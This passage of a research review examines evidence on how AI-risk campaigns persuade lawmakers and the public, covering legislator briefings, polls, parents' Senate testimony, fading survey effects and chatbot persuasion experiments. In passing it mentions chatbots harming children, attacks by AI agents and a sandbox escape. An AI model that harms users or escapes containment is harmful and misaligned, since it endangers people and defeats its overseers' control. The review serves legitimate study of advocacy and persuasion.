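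A campaign can fix the selection problem by assigning its briefings at random. Zelizer did this with state legislators in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) and explains the procedure in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. He prepared research briefings on 16 pending bills and briefed each of about 75 legislators on four of them, chosen at random. That gives about 300 cases in which a legislator heard a briefing on a bill and 900 in which the same legislators did not, so differences in their support can be credited to the briefing. The experiment wasn't about AI, but ControlAI could use the same method. It could randomly choose which of the lawmakers who agree to meet get a briefing this month and which get one in three months, then compare what the two groups say in public before the second group is briefed.

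### Showing lawmakers what their constituents think

Campaigners often bring polls to these meetings. García Martínez shows parliamentarians a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of British people wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. She says that parliamentarians generally respond well to it, and that some care about polls more than others.

No study appears to have tested whether showing legislators their constituents' views on AI changes their position, and experiments on other subjects have had mixed results. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson sent a random half of New Mexico's state representatives the results of a poll of their districts on a spending proposal, and those members voted more in line with local opinion than the rest. But when Kalla and Porter later invited 2,346 American legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions,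 only 11% did so, and those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

One difference is that the New Mexico poll covered a vote members were about to cast. Most AI polls are national and cover general principles, so a legislator can reasonably doubt that they reflect opinion in her district or on the bill in front of her.

Stevens and Willems (2024) studied 158 interest groups that tried to influence the European Commission on 65 issues. Groups that emphasised public support did better than those that emphasised expertise, but the advantage depended partly on how salient the issue was. The Commission is not a legislature. The groups also chose their own tactics, so the successful ones may have had other advantages. If the pattern holds for AI, a poll may help a briefing as much as a list of supporting scientists.

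### Parents before a Senate subcommittee

On 16 September 2025, three parents told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee what chatbots had done to their children. They were Matthew Raine, the father of Adam Raine; Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer had killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot; and a mother who testified anonymously that her son had harmed himself. Bills followed within weeks, but the longer sequence of events makes it harder to credit the parents for them.

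| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce a bill to let people sue companies over harm from generative AI |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI |
| January 2025 | A California state senator introduces a bill on companion chatbots |
| August 2025 | Reuters reports that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Hawley opens an investigation; the Raines sue OpenAI |
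| 16 September 2025 | The parents testify |
| 29 September 2025 | Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduce a bill to make AI companies liable for defective products |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs the companion chatbot bill |
| 28 October 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors |

Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was already investigating Meta and had been trying for two years to make AI companies liable, so the parents can't have been what first interested him in the subject. Committee chairs usually hold hearings to build support for something they want to do, so his views may have led to the testimony rather than the reverse. The California law also came after the hearing, but its sponsor had introduced the bill eight months earlier.

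The parents could still have influenced lawmakers in ways that the dates don't show. Their lawsuits were part of why journalists and senators were paying attention, and Garcia had publicly supported the California bill. The ban on companions for minors is also narrower than Hawley's earlier proposals, and it fits what the parents described. But the subcommittee also heard from a psychologist and a child-safety advocate that day, and the Meta story would have been a reason to write such a bill even if no parent had testified. Neither federal bill became law in 2025.

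Separating the parents' influence from everything else would take an experiment. A researcher could send a recording of Garcia's testimony to a random half of the offices in the House of Representatives, send the other half the same facts in a staff memo, and count who co-sponsors a bill. But if a fifth of members would co-sponsor without the recording, a test on all 435 offices could reliably detect only an increase of about 11 percentage points or more. State legislatures have more than 7,000 members in total, which is one reason Schiff and Schiff chose to study state legislators.

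### Scientists and laboratory staff

Lawmakers in both parties say they would listen to academics on particular questions. Jacobson and colleagues asked their 129 state legislators to rank seven kinds of stakeholder. Democrats and Republicans both ranked academics and think tanks second on average on the ethical and social effects of AI, and third on security and economic competition. The parties disagreed most about private companies, which Republicans ranked much higher.

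Two cases from Colorado seem to support this. In 2021, a bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, after a hearing with no academic witnesses. In 2022, six academics gave evidence for a bill to restrict facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it. But ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce had opposed the first bill or asked for radical changes, while only two witnesses opposed the second. Debate on the first bill also centred on racial discrimination, which divides the parties. The academics may have helped, but the second bill was easier for Republicans to support.

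ControlAI says its briefings led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. According to Andrea in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, the witnesses included the physicist Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and ControlAI's own staff.

The clearest comparison with the American parents comes from Britain in September 2026, although the laboratory staff involved were addressing the public, not lawmakers. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the Labour MP Darren Jones then wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene. Jones argued that governments should step in whether the warnings were genuine or hype. Around the same time, an Anthropic engineer,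 Jacob Coxon, resigned with a similar warning. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti claims that this woke up lawmakers around the world, but he leads ControlAI and was urging them to pass a ban.

The most concrete step was a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September. Like Hawley, Sobel had made up his mind earlier. He already supported ControlAI, which drafted the bill, and in March he had proposed letting ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. The summer's attacks by AI agents are another possible cause of the wider interest, and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the bill as following them. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

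*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. By May, 93 MPs and peers had signed ControlAI's milder statement. Even if all of the 70 had also signed that statement, about a quarter of its signatories did not join the request for a ban.

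Burnham accepts much of the warning. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he told a committee of MPs that the government's AI Security Institute believes, though it isn't certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in November 2027. His government has rejected both the ban and a domestic "kill switch", so government scientists appear to have persuaded him of the danger but not of the remedy that campaigners want.

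## Whether survey effects last and carry over to behaviour

Most experiments on AI messages measure people's opinions within minutes of the message. An election or a vote on a bill may come months later, after opponents have replied, and a campaign needs some people to act on their opinions. No published experiment on AI risk appears to have tested delay, opposing messages and action together, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects, such as climate change.

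### How fast effects fade

Researchers measure fading by interviewing the message group and the comparison group again, and calculating:

share remaining = later difference between the groups ÷ first difference

*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a study that interviewed 2,588 people about climate change in five waves. After a week, 32% of the effect of a single message remained, compared with 83% after three messages. Repetition made the effect last longer but didn't make it bigger, and the advantage had gone after eight weeks, when only 6–8% of people remained persuaded.

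Other effects have lasted longer. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), five opinion articles moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* cites work by Kuziemko and colleagues, who gave people detailed, interactive information about inequality and found that some effects were of similar size a month later. Articles and interactive lessons may have lasting effects because they contain more information than a slogan, but these studies didn't randomly vary length.

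Older results are mixed. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* reports one effect that had almost vanished within a week. It also reports an experiment by Druckman and Nelson in which a frame about special interests raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the effect was 0.41 points, but only about half of the participants came back, so the later figure could be due to chance.

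In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British adults held text conversations, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a chatbot or a human who argued for one of ten policies. The researchers re-interviewed 2,782 of them five to ten months later. The chatbots' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

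| What people received | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One message on climate change | One week | 32% |
| Three messages on climate change | One week | 83% |
| Frame about special interests | Ten days | 58% |
| Conversation with a chatbot | Usually about ten months | 14% |
| Conversation with a human persuader | Usually about ten months | 5% |

The rows don't form a single curve, because the subjects and the amount of persuasion differ. But they suggest that most of the effect of a single short message is likely to fade, possibly within days. In the chatbot study, at least some of the persuasion was real, because people who change an answer only to please a researcher are unlikely to keep it changed for ten months.

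No AI-risk experiment appears to have re-interviewed its participants. Both surveys in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* took place on the day of the event, so it is unknown whether the attendees who raised their estimates still held them later.

Cost may be one reason, because smaller effects take larger samples to detect. Suppose a message about jobs raises support for mandatory safety tests by 4 points and fades like the single climate message, leaving about 1.3 points after a week. On a question that splits people evenly, the sample-size formula gives about 24,000 people in each group to detect 1.3 points reliably, compared with 2,450 for the original 4 points.

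### When people hear the other side

Campaigners who warn about AI will eventually face counterarguments, such as that regulation would delay new medicines or help China. How much these replies weaken the warning depends partly on how strong each argument is. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a study of how AI systems pass information to each other, summarises research finding that strong frames move opinion more than weak ones, even when both are equally long, come from the same source and appear equally often. A frame is strong if it uses considerations that people already associate with the subject and find relevant, and weak if its considerations don't come to mind or seem irrelevant.

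No published experiment appears to have compared warnings about AI risk paired with industry replies against the warnings alone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which each AI expert read only one text, either one of three warnings, including an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, or a news article that avoided existential risk. Everyone in Engagious's groups heard both a pro-AI script and one from the other side, so we can't tell what either script would have done alone.

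The closest result comes from Battiston and colleagues' experiment on AI and work. Their pessimistic statement raised support for political intervention by 6.7 points and their optimistic one lowered it by 2.6, for a combined effect of +4.1. The balanced statement raised support by 4.0. The match is partly luck, since each estimate could easily be off by a couple of points. The balanced statement also came from one politician who admitted uncertainty, not from two opponents attacking each other. Still, the result suggests that a reply reduces a warning's effect without cancelling it.

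Timing would then matter as much as strength, because the side that speaks last would have an advantage, though repeating the earlier message would reduce it. Suppose a warning and a reply each move support by 4 points in opposite directions. If people hear both on the same day, support doesn't change. If the reply comes a week later and the warning has faded like the single climate message, support ends up 2.7 points lower than where it started. If people had heard three warnings, and the effect had faded as it did after three climate messages, support would end up only 0.7 points lower.

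### Five arguments on each side

In its August 2025 survey, the University of Maryland briefed 1,202 adults on a proposal that the government should require tests for AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or medical cover. Respondents then read five arguments for the proposal and five against it, in alternation, and rated how convincing each one was. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full wording.

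| Argument for tests | Convincing | Reply | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | Government should act only on clear evidence, because caution hurts innovation | 60% |
| Companies cut corners to beat their rivals | 84% | Industry can set standards faster than government | 64% |
| A program wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud | 84% | Companies are already liable under existing laws | 62% |
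| Insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59% |
| AI treats some groups worse than others | 77% | Federal officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

At least 43% of people must have found both the first argument and its reply convincing, since 83% were convinced by the argument and 60% by the reply. The arguments for tests had a clearer lead when only "very convincing" answers were counted. The story about false accusations of fraud got 47%, compared with 20% for its reply.

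The highest-rated argument against tests was that federal officials would insert their own values, which 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats found convincing. It came within 8 points of the argument about bias. Campaigners who want tests should probably prepare an answer to it before they answer the argument about innovation. But these figures are people's own ratings of arguments, which predict persuasion poorly.

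After reading all ten arguments, 79% of respondents favoured the tests, although the last argument was against them. In February 2026 the same organisation, the Program for Public Consultation, asked a new national sample a similar question without the briefing or the arguments, and 78% were in favour. Hearing both sides seems to have left support unchanged.

That comparison has two problems. The surveys were six months apart, and respondents were not randomly assigned to see the arguments. Also, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the researchers chose the 2026 questions because those policies had won support from both parties in the earlier, detailed surveys, so a policy whose support collapsed once people heard the case against it would have been left out. Without arguments, 79% favoured a treaty against autonomous weapons, whereas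 the University of Maryland had earlier found 74% in favour after people saw arguments. The lower figure could be due to the arguments or to the international enforcement agency that only the earlier question included.

None of the arguments about decision-making programs concerned extinction or the race with China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, reports that 66% of Americans prefer policies that limit rapid AI development. It concludes that the prospect of China taking the lead can soften this support, though allowing rapid development remains a minority position.

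### Asking and telling on Facebook

People looking at Facebook are free to scroll past a message. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don’t ask*, worked with the British branch of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, to test advertisements on over 350,000 Facebook users near Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), from the London School of Economics, explains that each user saw one version in the week before a local talk. The researchers varied two things:

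- The tone was either an exhortation ("don't stand by idly") or a polite request.
- The picture showed a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people.

In earlier focus groups, people said they preferred the polite request, but on Facebook the exhortation got more clicks, and it did best beside the picture of a flood. LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026) reports that requests did worse in every city and with every picture.

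This is good evidence against choosing a tone by asking a focus group, but weaker evidence about what makes people act. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on "Tell don't ask"*, notes that even the best combination got clicks from only about 2% of users in one city and about 1.5% in the other two. Some people may have clicked out of curiosity or to confirm a prejudice. Shreedhar says the team couldn't measure who came to the talks.

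Her summary that "Asking nicely backfires" goes too far. Clicks can't show that an advertisement did worse than no advertisement, because users who see none have nothing to click. Facebook also chooses who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, so the advertisements in the two tones may have reached slightly different people.

Shreedhar's explanation is congruence: the tone has to suit the situation, so a polite request beside a picture of a flood makes the emergency seem less serious. If she is right, an urgent tone might suit a message about a chatbot that has harmed a child better than one about extinction, for which no photograph exists. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI.

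The low click rate also limits how much a message that works in a survey can shift public opinion. Suppose a page about AI raises support for safety tests by 4 points among its readers, and 2% of the people who see the advertisement click through and read it. Support among everyone who saw the advertisement rises by 0.08 points, or 8 people in 10,000. A page with half the effect would produce the same rise if twice as many people read it.

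### Opinions and signatures in one study

Clicks record behaviour but reveal little about opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both in two preregistered experiments on 14,779 British adults. The experiments ran in September 2025 and March 2026 and worked like this:

1. Participants said how far they supported one of eight real petitions and the organisation behind it.
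2. Chance assigned them to a chatbot that tried to get them to sign, or to one that discussed something neutral, such as recycling. The conversation took about seven minutes.
3. They rated their support again.
4. Those who wanted to sign went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The researchers counted only people who finished.

Petition signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Support for the petitions also rose, but the conversations that changed opinion most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

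Different strategies seem to work for changing opinions and for getting people to act. Chatbots that supplied facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions, but in the second experiment they produced the smallest rise in signatures (16.2 points). Signatures rose by 21.2 points when chatbots helped people plan when and how they would act, and by 23.7 points when chatbots could combine all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

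The correlations are imprecise. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. With 15 versions, 0.05 is compatible with −0.47 to 0.55. The second experiment had about 1,000 people per strategy, so chance alone could shift each strategy's effect on signing by almost 4 points, while the results spanned only 7.5 points. That much noise would obscure any relationship. The study makes a close match between opinion and action unlikely, but doesn't show that they are unrelated.

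It also seems to conflict with *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, the review that supported choosing messages by their effect on opinions. But the review averaged over many kinds of message and many subjects, so its conclusion can be true on average and still fail in individual comparisons. Campaigners who want signatures should count them, as Social Change Lab did in its British trial.

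Neither experiment included a petition on AI risk. The closest were a petition against facial recognition and, in the first experiment, one on nuclear war, which is at least a warning about mass death. Participants were also paid to stay in the conversation. The researchers suggest that getting people to engage at all may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right technique.

Fading matters less for a petition signature than for an opinion, because the signature still counts after the signer has forgotten the argument. But the persuasion may no longer affect how that person responds to the next request. In the study of persuasive conversations by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a chatbot raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence in the pound, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation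 decision. So a campaign should ask for an action while it has people's attention, and make a new appeal for each later one.

### Whether a winning message wins again

Campaigns often run one test and use the winner for months. Luke Hewitt, who co-wrote the petition study, and other researchers analysed 146 advertising experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and over 500,000 people, and included every test on one platform, so failures weren't left out. Some advertisements persuaded more than others, though the differences were small. Popular theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited use in predicting which ones would work, and what worked depended on the context.

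This counts against borrowing a rule such as "talk about jobs" from one test and applying it to the next. It says less about whether the same advertisement would win twice. Some of any winner's lead is luck, and how much can be estimated:

expected lead next time = observed lead × T² ÷ (T² + N²)

If the true effects of different messages have a standard deviation of 1 point and each group has about 625 people, chance adds a standard deviation of about 2 points to the results. Real differences then account for about a fifth of the variance in results, 1 ÷ (1 + 4), so a message that finished 4 points above average would be expected to finish only about 0.8 points above average in a repeat. With groups of 10,000, the standard deviation from chance falls to about half a point and the expected lead is 3.2 points.

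Results can depend on place as well as chance. In the Extinction Rebellion trial, exhortations worked better than requests in all three cities, but the best combination of tone and picture varied by city. Cardiff had the weakest response despite its higher risk of flooding, and Shreedhar suggests that people respond to a risk only when they know about it.

The same could be true of AI over time. Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking predates the attack on Hugging Face. People who knew loss of control only from films may now recall it from the news, which would make it a stronger frame. Rankings from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how messages would rank in late 2026, particularly those about security and loss of control. Extinction could still come last, since a sandbox escape doesn't make everyone's death much easier to picture. Nobody appears to have repeated the ranking test or the British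 trial.

### A study that would answer the practical question

A campaigner wants to know which message still makes a difference after a month and a rebuttal, and whether it gets anyone to act. One experiment could test this:

1. Recruit 25,000 adults and ask whether they support mandatory safety tests and which issues matter most to them.
2. Assign each person by chance to a message about extinction, security, jobs or harm to children, or to a text on an unrelated subject. Write three versions of each message. Keep the same professor as messenger and the same law as the request.
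3. Offer a random half of each group a link to a real petition straight away, and count completed signatures.
4. A week later, show a random half of everyone an industry reply, and show the rest an unrelated text.
5. Four weeks after the first session, repeat the opening questions and offer the petition to the people who haven't seen it.

The opening question in step 1 saves a great deal of money. If people's first and last answers have a correlation of r, researchers can adjust for the first answer and need only (1 − r²) times as many people. Detecting a 2-point effect would normally take 9,800 people per group. Assuming r is 0.8, it would take about 3,500. A group of 5,000 would still have that many if 70% returned, which is a little above the return rate in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' follow-up.

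| Question | Smallest difference the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| Does a message still raise support for tests after four weeks? | 2 points |
| Does it raise signing on the day? | 3.4 points |
| Does it raise signing after four weeks? | 4 points |
| Does the reply damage one frame more than another? | 4 points |

The signing figures assume that a quarter of people sign when shown no message. The study is weakest on the last row, because it would probably not detect the difference if a reply reduced the effect of extinction messages by 2 points more than that of jobs messages.

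A sample of this size is realistic. Stanford's *How to motivate collective action on climate* describes a study that tested, on over 30,000 Americans, 17 ways of encouraging collective action. The most successful gave examples of past campaigns that had changed policy, showed a video of climate marches and asked people to think about friendships they might form. An AI version could add a sixth group that read the extinction message followed by examples of successful campaigns, which would also test for fatalism.

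The two best messages should then run as real advertisements, with towns randomly assigned to get one message, the other or neither. Researchers could then compare petition signatures by postcode, so that the results include people who scrolled past the advertisements. Repeating the study with the same texts six months later would show whether the ranking of messages still holds.
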